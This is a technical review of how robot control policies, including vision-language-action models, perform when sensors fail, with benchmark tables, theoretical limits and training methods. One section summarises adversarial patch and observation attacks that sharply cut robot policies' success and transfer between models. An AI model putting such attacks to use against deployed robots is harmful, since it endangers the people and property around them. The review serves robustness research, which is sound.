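The wrist camera barely affects performance under standard conditions but improves it by 43 points when the scene camera has moved. An engineer who removed the wrist camera because of the standard result would lose the robot's main protection against a knocked scene camera. In the last row, the policy does better without the wrist camera, perhaps because a changed starting pose also changes that camera's view.

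Some faults remove only part of the information. A frozen camera, for example, still delivers the first image, which may show where the mug is, so the right comparison is a policy trained with frozen images. Suh and colleagues' training with black frames provides this kind of estimate for blackout, and it shows that most of π0.5's loss with a black scene camera was avoidable.

### Blank instructions and changed goals

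The written instruction is an input to a VLA but not a sensor reading, so leaving it blank isn't a sensor fault. It is still a useful test case because an experimenter can change the correct behaviour by rewriting the instruction, without changing the scene.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLAs on LIBERO's four groups of ten tasks, with and without instructions. The table gives the results for two of the three VLAs.

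| Task group | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction | OpenVLA-OFT, blank | π0.5, instruction | π0.5, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 83.2% | 98.8% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 10.0% | 98.0% | 10.2% |
| Long | 94.5% | 85.0% | 92.4% | 71.6% |

On the Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT does as well without an instruction as with one. The layout of each scene reveals its task, so the policy can succeed from the image alone. The Goal tasks all share one scene, so the image doesn't reveal the task. Without an instruction, both policies succeeded on almost exactly 10% of attempts, the same rate as a policy that always carried out the same one of the ten tasks.

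Fei and colleagues ran the same test on OpenVLA-OFT. They agree with Fang and colleagues about the Object tasks but report a significant drop only on the Long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse Fang and colleagues found on the Goal tasks. The collapse is easier to believe, because the image is the same for all ten Goal tasks and so can't indicate which one to do.

When Fei and colleagues changed OpenVLA-OFT's instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually carried out the original task. For example, when told to put the butter in the basket, it put the alphabet soup there. A tester who only tried removing the instruction on the Object tasks could therefore wrongly conclude that the policy copes well without it.

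Fang and colleagues measured this on a larger set of changed instructions. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of episodes and the old one in 78.6%, while π0.5 completed them in 13.2% and 60.9%. The policies had little or no training on the new tasks in those scenes, so a lack of skill may explain some of the failures. But when the group removed the old target from some of the scenes and kept the new instructions, average success over three policies rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, so a lack of skill doesn't explain all of them.

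π0.5 still responds to the instruction to some extent. *InstructMove* (2026) describes a test with 100 fixed scenes in which π0.5 could use a new instruction to find a different object, but often grasped something even when the instruction named no valid target. The instruction had much more influence on which object the arm went for than on whether it grasped at all.

Randomly removing an input during training can make this problem worse. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with randomly missing instructions, then used the resulting policy in a scheme meant to strengthen the effect of language. On one group of scenes, it succeeded at the new tasks in 3.7% of episodes, compared with 24.4% for the ordinary policy, and carried out the old task in 86.5%, compared with 56.9%. Such a policy would probably lose little performance when the instruction is blank, because it has learned to act without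 one.

### Is the motion really memorised?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that these policies recall whole sequences of actions. If that were literally true, the arm could work with its cameras off, but *DeRail* (2026) reports that success fell almost to zero when experimenters replaced every image with a constant average image. This happened even though the objects in LIBERO are nearly always in the same places. The arms moved erratically, repeated one movement or barely moved. When the experimenters left the images alone and changed the instruction to "remain still", the policies often carried on with the task.

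The motion therefore seems to depend on what the cameras show. In training, a grasp nearly always follows an image of a gripper close to a bowl, so the policy has learned to grasp in that position. *DeRail* also reports a test in which the instruction changed partway through an episode. The experimenters deleted any planned commands and cleared the policy's stored context at the change, so neither could explain a continued motion. π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of episodes when the instruction changed at step 10, but in only 34.4% when it changed at step 25, after the arm had moved closer to the first object.

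A late change also leaves the arm in a harder starting position, but that can't be the whole explanation. In a second simulator, π0.5 completed 5.8% of tasks after a change between steps 15 and 21. The experimenters then added a correction that identified other tasks whose demonstrated paths ran close to the gripper's current position, and pushed the arm's commands away from those π0.5 would give for these tasks. This raised success to 54.6% without retraining, so at least half of the episodes could still be completed after the change.

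### Hiding an object and moving it

*LIBERO-VPro* applies the same idea to camera input. It tests six policies on LIBERO's 40 tasks, with 96 kinds of change and about 196,000 simulated episodes. Three of the policies are VLAs and three are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop. The table gives success rates for three of the six. The rows on masking, missing cameras and outdated images show averages over several variants.

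| What changes | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.2% | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| Mask over the target object | 93.4% | 91.3% | 93.4% |
| Mask over the destination | 95.7% | 54.3% | 95.1% |
| Mask over the gripper or a contact area | 47.5% | 16.2% | 69.4% |
| Brief blackouts or noise | 82.8% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| One camera missing | 22.7% | 29.3% | 10.1% |
| One camera's images out of date | 20.5% | 24.0% | 17.0% |
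| The two cameras contradict each other | 59.2% | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| Target has a different shape | 85.4% | 81.7% | 88.2% |
| Extra object of the target's colour | 93.0% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Extra object in the arm's usual path | 36.0% | 31.8% | 38.5% |
| Other object in the target's usual place | 22.3% | 4.3% | 4.8% |

Masking the target lowers π0.5's average success rate by only 3.8 percentage points. That average includes mild cases, because the masks covered 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the object and some schedules applied them for only part of the episode. But if the four sizes count equally and smaller masks never improve success, the success rate with the target fully covered must still average at least about 82%.

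π0.5 coped with the mask largely by relying on the target being in its usual place. In the test in the last row, both cameras work normally, but the target has been moved and a different object is in its usual place. π0.5's success falls by 75 points, to 22.3%. Any sensor that measured the target's position would have measured the new position too, so the other sensors can't be the main reason the policy coped with the mask.

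The change moves the target and puts a distractor in its old place. Zhou and colleagues' results show that moving the target can be enough to cause failure. In *LIBERO-VPro*, the gripper also touched only the wrong object much more often with this change than with other distractors, so the arm does seem biased toward the old location. Adding a similar object elsewhere lowers π0.5's score by 3 to 9 points, so clutter alone isn't the cause. A run with the target moved and its old place left empty would separate the two effects.

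For all six policies, hiding the gripper lowered performance more than hiding the target or the destination, which suggests that the policies use the view of the gripper. Together with the results from *DeRail*, this fits a policy that tracks the gripper and steers it towards a familiar place. But some of the loss may come from missingness bias, a reaction to the mask itself. Retraining one of the policies with the gripper masked would show how much.

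In an even stricter test, the world-action model LingBot-VA received one real image and then only its own predictions of later images. It completed 53.8% of the tasks overall, including 81.0% of the Goal tasks and 22.0% of the Long tasks. A policy can therefore complete more than half of these tasks without a new image after the first, if it has a good substitute for the missing ones.

*LIBERO-VPro* labels masking as a diagnostic test, in which high success may reflect habit. But its overall average, 64.5% for π0.5, gives the masking tests the same weight as the others, so they raise the overall average of a policy that ignores the target.

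### Two hundred trials on a physical arm

The benchmark's developers repeated four of the changes on a Franka Research 3, a physical arm with a scene camera and a wrist camera. They ran π0.5 and LaWAM, another world-action model, on two tasks. One task was to pick up an object and place it, and the other was to move an object across the tabletop. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

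| Condition | π0.5, pick and place | LaWAM, pick and place | π0.5, move | LaWAM, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Scene camera black | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target erased from the scene camera's image | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other object in the target's usual place | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scene camera one planning cycle late | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

Both policies failed on both tasks when another object took the target's place, as they did in simulation. Even with only ten trials per condition, the drop from eight or ten successes is too large to be chance. The results for delayed images are less clear. LaWAM fell from eight successes to four on the second task, a drop that chance would produce about one time in six. The delay did not affect π0.5 on that task, but π0.5 failed eight times out of ten on the other, so testing on either task alone would have given a misleading picture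 of its tolerance.

Erasing the target from one camera's image was almost as damaging as blacking out the camera, even though the wrist camera's image was unaltered. In simulation, masks had only a small effect, but conflicting images were also damaging. When only one of the two cameras showed an object, π0.5 succeeded in 56.8% of episodes, far below its 93.4% with masks. An image with the target erased looks like an ordinary view of a table without it, as in Suh and colleagues' tests with invisible objects, whereas a mask may leave the rest of the familiar scene to guide the arm. The physical trials did not include masks, so they can't confirm that masking the target has little effect outside the simulator.

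### Experiments that separate the explanations

A blind baseline shows how much success is possible without information from the sensor. For a walking robot, it can be a set of oscillators, and for an arm, it can be a replay of commands from an earlier successful episode. Switching off an ordinary policy's cameras is not a substitute. Fei and colleagues found near-zero success with all-black images, but this may reflect how the policies react to black images, so it doesn't show that the tasks are impossible without cameras.

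Random commands are usually too weak a baseline. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that require memory, reports one success in 4,500 episodes with random commands. On seven tasks where the robot had to choose among equally likely options, π0.5, which received only current images and had no memory of earlier ones, succeeded in 33 of 140 episodes. A skilled arm that guessed which option to pick would be expected to succeed in 35.3 episodes, with a standard deviation of 5.1. The 33 successes are far above the random-command baseline, but they don't show an ability to choose, because guessing would do about as well.

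Joint removal tests whether something else is compensating for a lost sensor. The tester removes the sensor and its suspected backup, then compares the result with removing the backup alone. If losing the sensor makes a large difference once the backup is gone, the backup was compensating for it. Shapley values rest on the same kind of comparison. To test whether memory is compensating, the tester clears it when the fault begins. Each removal can also disrupt the policy because the input is unfamiliar, so a policy retrained without both sensors is again the safest comparison.

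The most direct experiment is to change the fact that the degraded sensor hides, so that the correct behaviour changes too. To test the scene camera, for example, the tester moves the mug to a new place and runs the arm twice, once with the camera working and once with its image blacked out.

| Camera working | Camera black | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Arm goes to the new place | Arm goes to the new place | Another sensor or memory supplies the mug's position |
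| Arm goes to the new place | Arm goes to the old place | The policy uses the camera, and the original loss was small because the mug rarely moved |
| Arm goes to the old place | Arm goes to the old place | The policy ignores the camera or repeats a familiar motion |

Moving the mug after the camera has gone black distinguishes the two possibilities in the first row. If the policy relies on memory, the arm goes to the mug's old position, whereas a working wrist camera can still guide it to the new one.

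The new behaviour must be something the policy can already do. In *LIBERO-VPro*, π0.5 succeeded in 97.1% of episodes when the images made it unclear whether a container was open, but in 64.8% when the container was actually closed and the arm had to open it first. The policy may have failed to use the visual evidence, or it may have recognised that the container was closed but had no practice in opening one before placing an object inside. Moving the mug between two positions that were both common in training avoids this problem, because a lack of skill wouldn't explain why a policy went to the wrong one.

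## How large can the loss become?

A sensor fault can make a robot fail its task completely. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because the remaining sensors don't show which action is right, or because an unstable robot falls over before the readings return. The rest depends on the pattern of the fault, and a pattern chosen to mislead the policy can cause a far larger loss than a random one of the same size.

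### When the remaining sensors don't determine the action

Suppose the mug is equally likely to be at the left or the right end of a table, and only the scene camera shows which end. If that camera goes black and the arm has one attempt, no policy can succeed more than half the time.

Many faults leave some information behind, and Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, showed how to turn what remains into an upper limit on performance. For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, the calculation needs two numbers. R_blind is the best average reward available without looking at the sensor, and I is the mutual information between the reading and the true state, which measures how much a reading reduces the uncertainty. In one version of the limit, a policy's average reward p can exceed R_blind only as far as this condition allows:

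p · ln(p / R_blind) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − R_blind)) ≤ I.

The left side is zero when p equals R_blind and grows as p rises above it. If a dirty camera still provides 0.1 nats of information about the mug's side (about 0.14 bits), the arm can succeed at most 72% of the time.

The previous section used retraining to find a lower bound on the best return without a sensor. This method gives an upper bound. In one simulation, a robot had to choose one of ten paths past six randomly placed obstacles. With a depth sensor that measured distance along only five rays, no policy could avoid a collision in more than 79% of attempts (with 95% confidence). A trained network with 50 rays avoided collisions in about 86%. A fault that reduced the denser sensor to five rays would therefore lower that network's success rate by at least about 7 percentage points, however well its developers had prepared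 it.

The unavoidable loss is small when a fixed plan works nearly as well as a responsive one. Majumdar and colleagues use a textbook problem in which a robot starts on one of five squares in a row, where one square is the goal and another is filled with lava. The commands "left, right, right" lead to the goal from every safe starting square. Over five time steps, this blind plan earns an average reward of 3.425, and the calculated limit for a robot with no position information is 3.5. A robot that always knew its position would earn 4.1, so losing the sensor lowers the best achievable average reward by between 0.6 and 0.675.

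The method requires a mathematical model of the sensor's errors and a finite list of actions. It must also go through the possible sequences of actions, so long tasks take a lot of computation. It would be hard to apply to a VLA that acts on camera images for hundreds of steps.

### How long an unstable robot can go without readings

An arm that loses its camera can often stop and hold its position, but a balancing robot can't pause. The simplest example is an inverted pendulum, a 1-metre pole with its weight at the top. Near the upright position, its tilt θ follows the linearised equation θ″ = (g/ℓ) · θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ℓ the length. One solution, the growing mode, increases exponentially at a rate of √(g/ℓ), or 3.13 per second. If the pole starts 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees) off balance along this mode and nothing controls it,

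θ(t) = 0.01 · exp(3.13t).

The tilt doubles every 0.22 seconds and reaches 0.2 radians (11 degrees) after ln(20)/3.13, or about 0.96 seconds. A 0.1-second outage multiplies the tilt by 1.4, and a one-second outage by 23.

A controller with memory could keep issuing commands based on where it expects the pole to be. But any error in that expectation grows at the same rate, so the 0.01 can also stand for the error in the controller's estimate of the tilt when the readings stopped. Making this error ten times smaller extends the time only from 0.96 to 1.69 seconds. With a pole a quarter as long, the original 0.96 seconds falls to 0.48. The length of an outage in seconds therefore means little unless the tester also knows how fast the robot's errors grow.

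The same comparison applies when readings go missing at random. Let λ be the factor by which an error grows between two readings, and suppose that each reading arrives with probability p, independently of the others. A run of k missed readings multiplies the squared error by λ^(2k) and occurs with a probability proportional to (1 − p)^k. The average squared error stays finite only if (1 − p)λ² is below 1, so the critical arrival rate is

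p = 1 − 1/λ².

*Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) proved this result for a broad class of linear systems, assuming the best possible estimator. The pendulum needs more than about 12% of its readings to arrive when there are 50 per second, and more than 71% when there are five.

This threshold only roughly separates safe from unsafe. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that it depends on how error is measured. Using the average absolute error instead of the squared error replaces λ² with λ, which lowers the requirement at five readings per second from 71% to 47%. Below the threshold, rare long outages dominate the average, and most short runs may look normal. A loose connector tends to lose readings in bursts, so it can do more harm than independent losses at the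 same overall rate.

### Balancing a pole with part of it hidden

*How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee et al., 2021) tested whether limits like these also appear in learned controllers. In its simulation, one camera films a cart that moves along a track to balance a 1-metre pole. The top of the pole is invisible, so the controller has to steer by the highest visible point, at height ℓ₀. The horizontal position of that point is the cart's position plus ℓ₀ · sin θ, where θ is the pole's angle from vertical. When ℓ₀ is small, a dangerous tilt barely changes this position, and a small measurement error can look like a tilt.

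The theory comes from robust control, the branch of engineering that studies how errors and disturbances affect a controlled system. Leong and Doyle (2016) used it in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* to explain why people find it harder to balance a stick while looking at a lower point. Every controller amplifies sensor noise by at least a certain factor at some frequency, and for a low visible point this minimum grows roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ₀. The table includes the minimum factors, calculated from the simulation's values with the formula used by Xu and colleagues.

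The group trained controllers with soft actor-critic, using the last 200 position estimates as input. The position was either exact or estimated by a neural network from depth or colour images. The typical error was about eight times larger with colour images than with depth images. Each entry gives the average number of steps before failure, out of 500 (ten seconds), and the share of 100 episodes that lasted the full time.

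| Highest visible point | Minimum noise amplification | Exact position | Depth images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 500 (100%) | 500 (100%) | 420 (58%) |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 500 (100%) | 500 (99%) | 252 (1%) |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 500 (100%) | 471 (69%) | 125 (0%) |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 89 (0%) | 93 (0%) | 81 (0%) |

Hiding the top tenth of the pole made no difference with exact positions, but with colour images it reduced the success rate from 58% to 1%. Occlusion and noise therefore did more damage together than either did alone, as the theory predicts. Training also took longer when less of the pole was visible. The group used robust control methods to design a second type of controller from a model fitted to data. With exact positions, its success rate also declined as the visible height fell, from 76% of episodes to 57%, 26% and then 0%.

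The theory predicts the trend better than it predicts the point at which the controller fails. At 0.7 metres the learned controller failed even with exact positions, which have no measurement noise to amplify. Xu and colleagues suspect that in such difficult settings only nearly optimal policies earn an informative reward, so the learning algorithm has little to learn from. The zeros in the last row therefore don't prove that the task is impossible at that height.

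Xu and colleagues trained a new controller for each condition, so their results, like those for the retrained policies in the previous section, estimate how well a controller can perform when trained with a reduced view. They don't measure how well a finished policy tolerates a sudden obstruction.

Later work shows that the size of an obstruction can be a poor predictor of its effect. *From Pixels to Torques with Linear Feedback* (2024) describes a physical cart-pole that stayed balanced with large parts of the camera image covered. Its position estimates became less accurate, but its simple linear policy gave weight to only a few pixels, and most of the covered pixels were not among them. Majumdar and colleagues extended the search for limits to tasks that linear equations don't describe.

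### Random errors and the worst case

A test with random noise estimates the loss from a typical error. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process to define the largest loss. At each step, an imaginary adversary replaces the policy's observation of the true state s with any member of a permitted set B(s), such as all sets of readings in which no sensor is off by more than ε. The policy acts on the false observation, but the effect of its action depends on the true state. The worst-case return is the lowest return that any such adversary can force. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes this from the older robust decision process, in which the adversary changes how the world responds,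 for instance by altering a robot's mass.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared random noise with deliberate attacks on three simulated walking robots, keeping both within the same ε. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for policies with ordinary training.

| Robot | No noise | Random noise | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
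| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random noise reduced the Hopper's return by 8% and the Walker's by 3%, while the Humanoid's rose slightly. The strongest attack reduced each robot's return by more than three quarters.

A simple calculation shows why random tests miss such cases. Suppose a command is the sum of n equally weighted readings, each of which can be wrong by up to ε. If the errors are random and evenly spread, most of them cancel. If every reading is wrong by the full ε and all the errors push the command the same way, the shift is √(3n) times the typical random one. The Humanoid receives 376 readings, so the worst shift would be about 34 times the typical one, and no feasible number of random trials would come close to it. Real networks aren't this simple, but they too combine many inputs. An adversary can also keep pushing in the same direction from step to step, whereas independent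 random errors partly cancel over time.

The confidence intervals in the section on scoring apply only to faults drawn at random in the same way as the tested ones. If a policy completes a thousand episodes without a failure, that puts an upper limit on its failure rate under such faults, but not on the damage from a fault that someone selected.

Training a policy against random errors may not protect it from errors chosen to make it fail. According to *Keep on Going* (2025), humanoid policies trained with random disturbances still failed when an attacker chose disturbances of the same kinds, no larger than those used in training.

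### What the performance bound guarantees

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also proved a limit on the worst-case loss. From any starting state, it is at most

α · max D(π(s), π(ŝ)), with α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max.

D is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities given the true observation s and those given a false one ŝ. It ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. The maximum is over all states and all permitted false observations. R_max is the largest reward in a single step, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. An adversary can reduce the policy's return only slightly if every permitted false observation leaves the action probabilities nearly unchanged.

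The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, but the discounted return can't exceed 100. The formula is therefore informative only if no permitted error changes the action probabilities by more than about 0.005.

The proof also assumes that the false observation depends only on the current state. A frozen camera breaks this assumption because its image depends on when the freeze began. Its error also grows, so the image soon falls outside any small set B(s). A black image is outside such a set from the start. A policy that performs very well under the worst small errors may therefore still fail when the camera goes black.

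### Altered images and robot policies

Recent tests on robot policies have found the same gap between random and deliberate damage. An adversarial patch is a small printed or digital pattern optimised to disrupt a network. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) added adversarial patches covering about 5% of the image to both camera views of OpenVLA-OFT in simulation. As a control, they used patches with random content that hid the same parts of the scene.

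| LIBERO task group | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 91% | 80% | 9% |
| Goal | 94% | 95% | 20% |

Removing the patch didn't undo the damage. When Wu and colleagues removed it on the Long tasks about two seconds after it began to affect the robot's commands, the policy completed the task in only 36.2% of episodes, compared with 95.7% after an equally long exposure to the random patch. When they instead added errors of the same size as those caused by the patch, the policy recovered in 89.9% of episodes if the errors were in random directions and 87.0% if they were all in one fixed direction. Neither the size of the errors nor their persistence therefore explains the harm, and the group did not identify what does. The failed robots ran out of time without having knocked anything out of the workspace.

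A random patch can cause a large loss. In Liu, Lin and colleagues' *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), a random pattern on the table reduced Fast-WAM's average success rate from 95.5% to 62.3%, and the most effective optimised pattern reduced it to 32.5%. The random pattern therefore caused about half as much loss as the optimised one. LaWAM's success rate fell from 99.0% to 92.3% with the random pattern and to about 37% with the optimised one. The group had optimised the pattern on Fast-WAM alone, so an attack can work on a policy that the attacker has never examined.

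These losses persist over repeated trials, so bad luck in a few episodes doesn't explain them. *BadWAM* (2026) describes attacks on world-action models in which the success measure stayed at about 0.40 to 0.43 over as many as 20 repeated trials, compared with nearly 1.0 without the attack. Large losses also occur outside simulators. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed printed patches in front of a physical arm, which succeeded in 20.3% of trials without a defence.

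### Why ordinary wear is different

These attacks are a poor estimate of the loss that dirt and ageing will cause. Dust doesn't settle in the pattern that most disrupts a particular network, and *BadWAM* reports that its perturbations were more concentrated than random noise and followed the edges of objects more closely. For accidental damage that resembles Wu and colleagues' random patch, the relevant loss is 11 points or none, not the worst-case 82 or 74. The worst-case figure matters when someone may tamper with the scene, or when a single failure would be so harmful that even a very unlikely pattern is an unacceptable risk.

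But ordinary faults are not always milder than attacks, because they can change the input much more. An attack limited to tiny changes in each pixel can't reproduce the effect of mud on the lens. Across the seven VLAs tested by Chen and colleagues, covering part of the image, with no adversary, reduced success to an average of 32.7% of its nominal rate, although their clean baseline may exaggerate that loss. Testing a list of realistic faults can't establish the largest possible loss either. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026), which tested eight disturbances, notes that the possible ones are effectively unlimited.

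A policy's resistance to attacks may not extend to random noise. A worst-case bound would cover every random error within the same limits, but training against one kind of attack doesn't provide such a bound. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a driving policy trained against attacks sometimes changed its actions by more than 0.2 under random noise, while another method kept the change below 0.15. The paper describes the consequences as moderate, such as an uncomfortable ride.

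### Certified bounds

An attack shows that performance can fall at least as far as it did in the test. On the Humanoid, one of the weaker attacks did no damage, so a tester who stopped at that attack would have missed the fall to 884. A stronger attack might lower performance further. A certificate instead proves that performance can't fall below some level for any error within a stated limit.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) obtains such a proof by adding random noise of standard deviation σ to every observation. The noise blurs the difference between true and altered readings, which limits what an adversary can achieve. If the policy succeeds with probability p while this noise is present, then under attack it still succeeds with a probability of at least

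Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B is the total size of the alterations, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares over the whole episode. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time with the noise, the guarantee is 74% when B equals σ and 36% when B is twice as large. *CROP* (2021) certifies average returns and chosen percentiles, and *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also covers altered actions.

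A missing certificate doesn't prove that a policy is weak. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a policy for the video game Pong that kept its perfect score of 21 under attack, but their method could not certify any of its actions. An ordinary policy also had no certified actions, and its score fell to −21, the lowest possible.

The guarantee from smoothing applies only to the policy with the added noise, which may perform worse than the original. It also covers only very small faults. A constant bias b in one sensor over 500 steps has a total size B of b · √500, or about 22b. To keep B at or below σ, the level of the added noise, the bias can be at most about σ/22. A blackout or a long freeze would usually exceed that limit many times over.

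## What makes a policy keep working when a sensor fails?

A policy can keep working when its remaining inputs contain enough information and it has learned to use them. Developers can prepare a policy by removing sensors at random during training, by adding a running estimate of whatever the robot can no longer observe, or by discarding readings that don't fit a prediction. Most tests of these methods use the same faults as training, so there is less evidence about how well the policies handle other faults.

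### Training with sensors missing

Sensor dropout training randomly removes some of a policy's inputs while it learns. Because the policy sometimes has to walk without a shin sensor, for example, it can't rely on that sensor for every command.

In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust* (presented in 2024 and published in 2025), Peri, Pandit and colleagues combined this training with a network component called the Robust Multimodal Encoder (RME). Along with the readings from joints and similar sensors, the RME receives a mask, a list with a 1 for each working sensor and a 0 for each missing one. If three joints are at 0.4, 0 and −0.2 radians and the third sensor fails, the input becomes (0.4, 0, 0) with the mask (1, 1, 0). The mask shows that the second zero is a real reading and the third value is missing. The network leaves out missing camera images, so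 it needs no substitute such as a black frame.

For each training batch, the group picks a random subset of the sensors, with at least one sensor but never all of them, and drops each sensor in the subset with a fixed probability.

The experimenters also set the mask correctly in the tests, so the policy always received a signal identifying the failed sensor. A robot in use would need a separate detector to supply that signal. If an encoder stuck at a plausible angle and nothing detected the fault, the mask would stay at 1, and this training doesn't prepare a policy for that case.

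The group first tested the method on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with seven sensors, in four tasks of walking or running forwards or backwards. Ordinary policies earned returns of 900 to 950 with all sensors working. When one sensor's readings became zero, the return depended heavily on which sensor failed. The most damaging failure left a return 5 to 20 times lower than the least damaging one. Policies with the RME and dropout training kept high average returns in all four tasks.

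The group next tested whether Cassie, a two-legged robot, could still follow commands to walk 2.43 metres and to turn a full circle on the spot. Each time in the table is the average of two trials on the physical robot. A robot that followed the commands exactly would take 9.7 seconds to walk the distance and 24 seconds to turn.

| Sensors lost | Walking, ordinary policy | Walking, RME | Turning, ordinary policy | Turning, RME |
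|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 s | 10.1 s | 25.0 s | 25.1 s |
| Left shin | Fell | 9.3 s | Fell | 25.2 s |
| Right shin | Fell | 9.2 s | Fell | 25.4 s |
| Left tarsus (lower leg) | 12.0 s | 7.8 s | 30.0 s | 25.8 s |
| Right tarsus | 13.0 s | 8.1 s | 32.5 s | 26.9 s |
| All four | Fell | 7.7 s | Fell | 25.4 s |

The RME policy still walked with all four sensors missing, so the remaining readings contain enough information to walk. It went about 27% faster than commanded, but the ordinary policy was 22% too fast even with every sensor working. The ordinary policy fell because it had learned to depend on sensors it didn't need to walk. These four sensors measure joints that have no motors. The group never removed a sensor that the motors' controller needs, so the result doesn't extend to those sensors.

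The clearest evidence that random removal matters comes from simulated robot arms with four image inputs (a colour and a depth image from each of two viewpoints). The table gives success rates averaged over the tests that removed some image inputs but left most in place. The third column is for the RME network trained without random removal. The fourth is for a network that trained with random removal but also had to reconstruct the missing images.

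| Task | Ordinary policy, nothing missing | RME, no random removal | Reconstruction | RME with random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 100% | 17% | 72% | 86% |
| Pick up household objects | 83% | 18% | 62% | 79% |
| Stack cubes | 96% | 15% | 72% | 82% |
| Open a drawer | 81% | 19% | 70% | 79% |
| Open a door | 76% | 28% | 65% | 77% |

A network that can run with an image missing still fails if it was never trained that way. Policies trained with images randomly removed kept about 70 to 80% of their success with all four images when only one remained. Randomly switching off individual neurons (dropout) protected the policies much less than removing whole sensors.

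The method's main drawback is longer training. Learning to pick up a cube took 20 hours instead of 13, and stacking cubes took 32 instead of 25, while Cassie's training time hardly changed. Cassie shows no clear loss of nominal performance, although a loss could easily go undetected with only two trials per condition.

### Removing the input the policy relies on most

Random removal treats all inputs alike, but a policy may depend on one far more than the others. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) for a physical two-armed robot. The model's inputs were images from three cameras, readings of the robot's motor currents and a written instruction. Motor currents rise when an arm pushes against something, so they give some information about contact.

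Their method estimates the policy's reliance on each kind of input from its attention weights, which determine how strongly each piece of input feeds into the network's next computation. The estimate for one kind of input, p, is its share of the total attention. At each training step, the method takes the input with the largest share at the previous step and sets it to zero in a random fraction of the examples. The fraction rises to 60% and returns to zero before training ends. A second component rewards the network for spreading its attention evenly. It subtracts λH from the training loss, where λ is 0.001 and

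H = −Σ p · log p, summed over the three kinds of input.

H is largest when each input receives a third of the attention.

The group compared this policy with one that was trained normally and one that dropped a randomly chosen input. To simulate intermittent vision loss, they blanked all three cameras with 10% probability each time the policy planned its next series of commands. Each entry below is the number of successes in five trials.

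| Task | Ordinary, vision working | Ordinary, vision loss | Targeted, vision working | Targeted, vision loss | Random, vision working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a bottle upright | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Throw away paper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
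| Total out of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

Under vision loss, the targeted policy succeeded 15 times and the ordinary policy twice, a gap far too large to be chance. The targeted policy's commands also jumped less when a plan made without vision arrived. Its jumps averaged 2.3 times the size of those in the same trial's normal plans, compared with 3.1 times for the ordinary policy. The targeted policy also succeeded 15 times without vision loss, but losing vision may still have done some harm. With 30 trials in each condition, the true success rate could have fallen by 20 points.

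With working cameras, the targeted policy performed no worse overall than the ordinary policy, but it never grasped the zipper's pull tab in five trials, while the ordinary policy did so in three of five. Shikada and colleagues suggest that relying less on vision might impair precise grasping. With so few trials, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in six.

It is harder to explain why random removal failed even with the cameras working, when it had succeeded for Peri and colleagues. The random version also lacked the reward for even attention, so the experiment can't show that choosing the dominant input made the difference. The attention figures suggest that the reward may account for much of the difference. Before any removal began, the reward alone had brought the attention shares for language, vision and motor currents to 0.29, 0.37 and 0.34, and they were the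 same at the end of training. In the policy trained with random removal, vision's share had returned to 0.95. The random version also removed the instruction in a third of the steps at which it removed anything, compared with 5% for the targeted version. A policy trained with the reward but no removal would help to separate these explanations.

The attention shares are an uncertain measure of how much the policy relies on each input. The network mixes the images with the instruction before it calculates the shares, so some of the attention credited to language may carry visual information. The vision-loss test used the same zeroing operation as training and did not include a camera that stays dark or one that freezes.

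### Does the protection extend to other faults?

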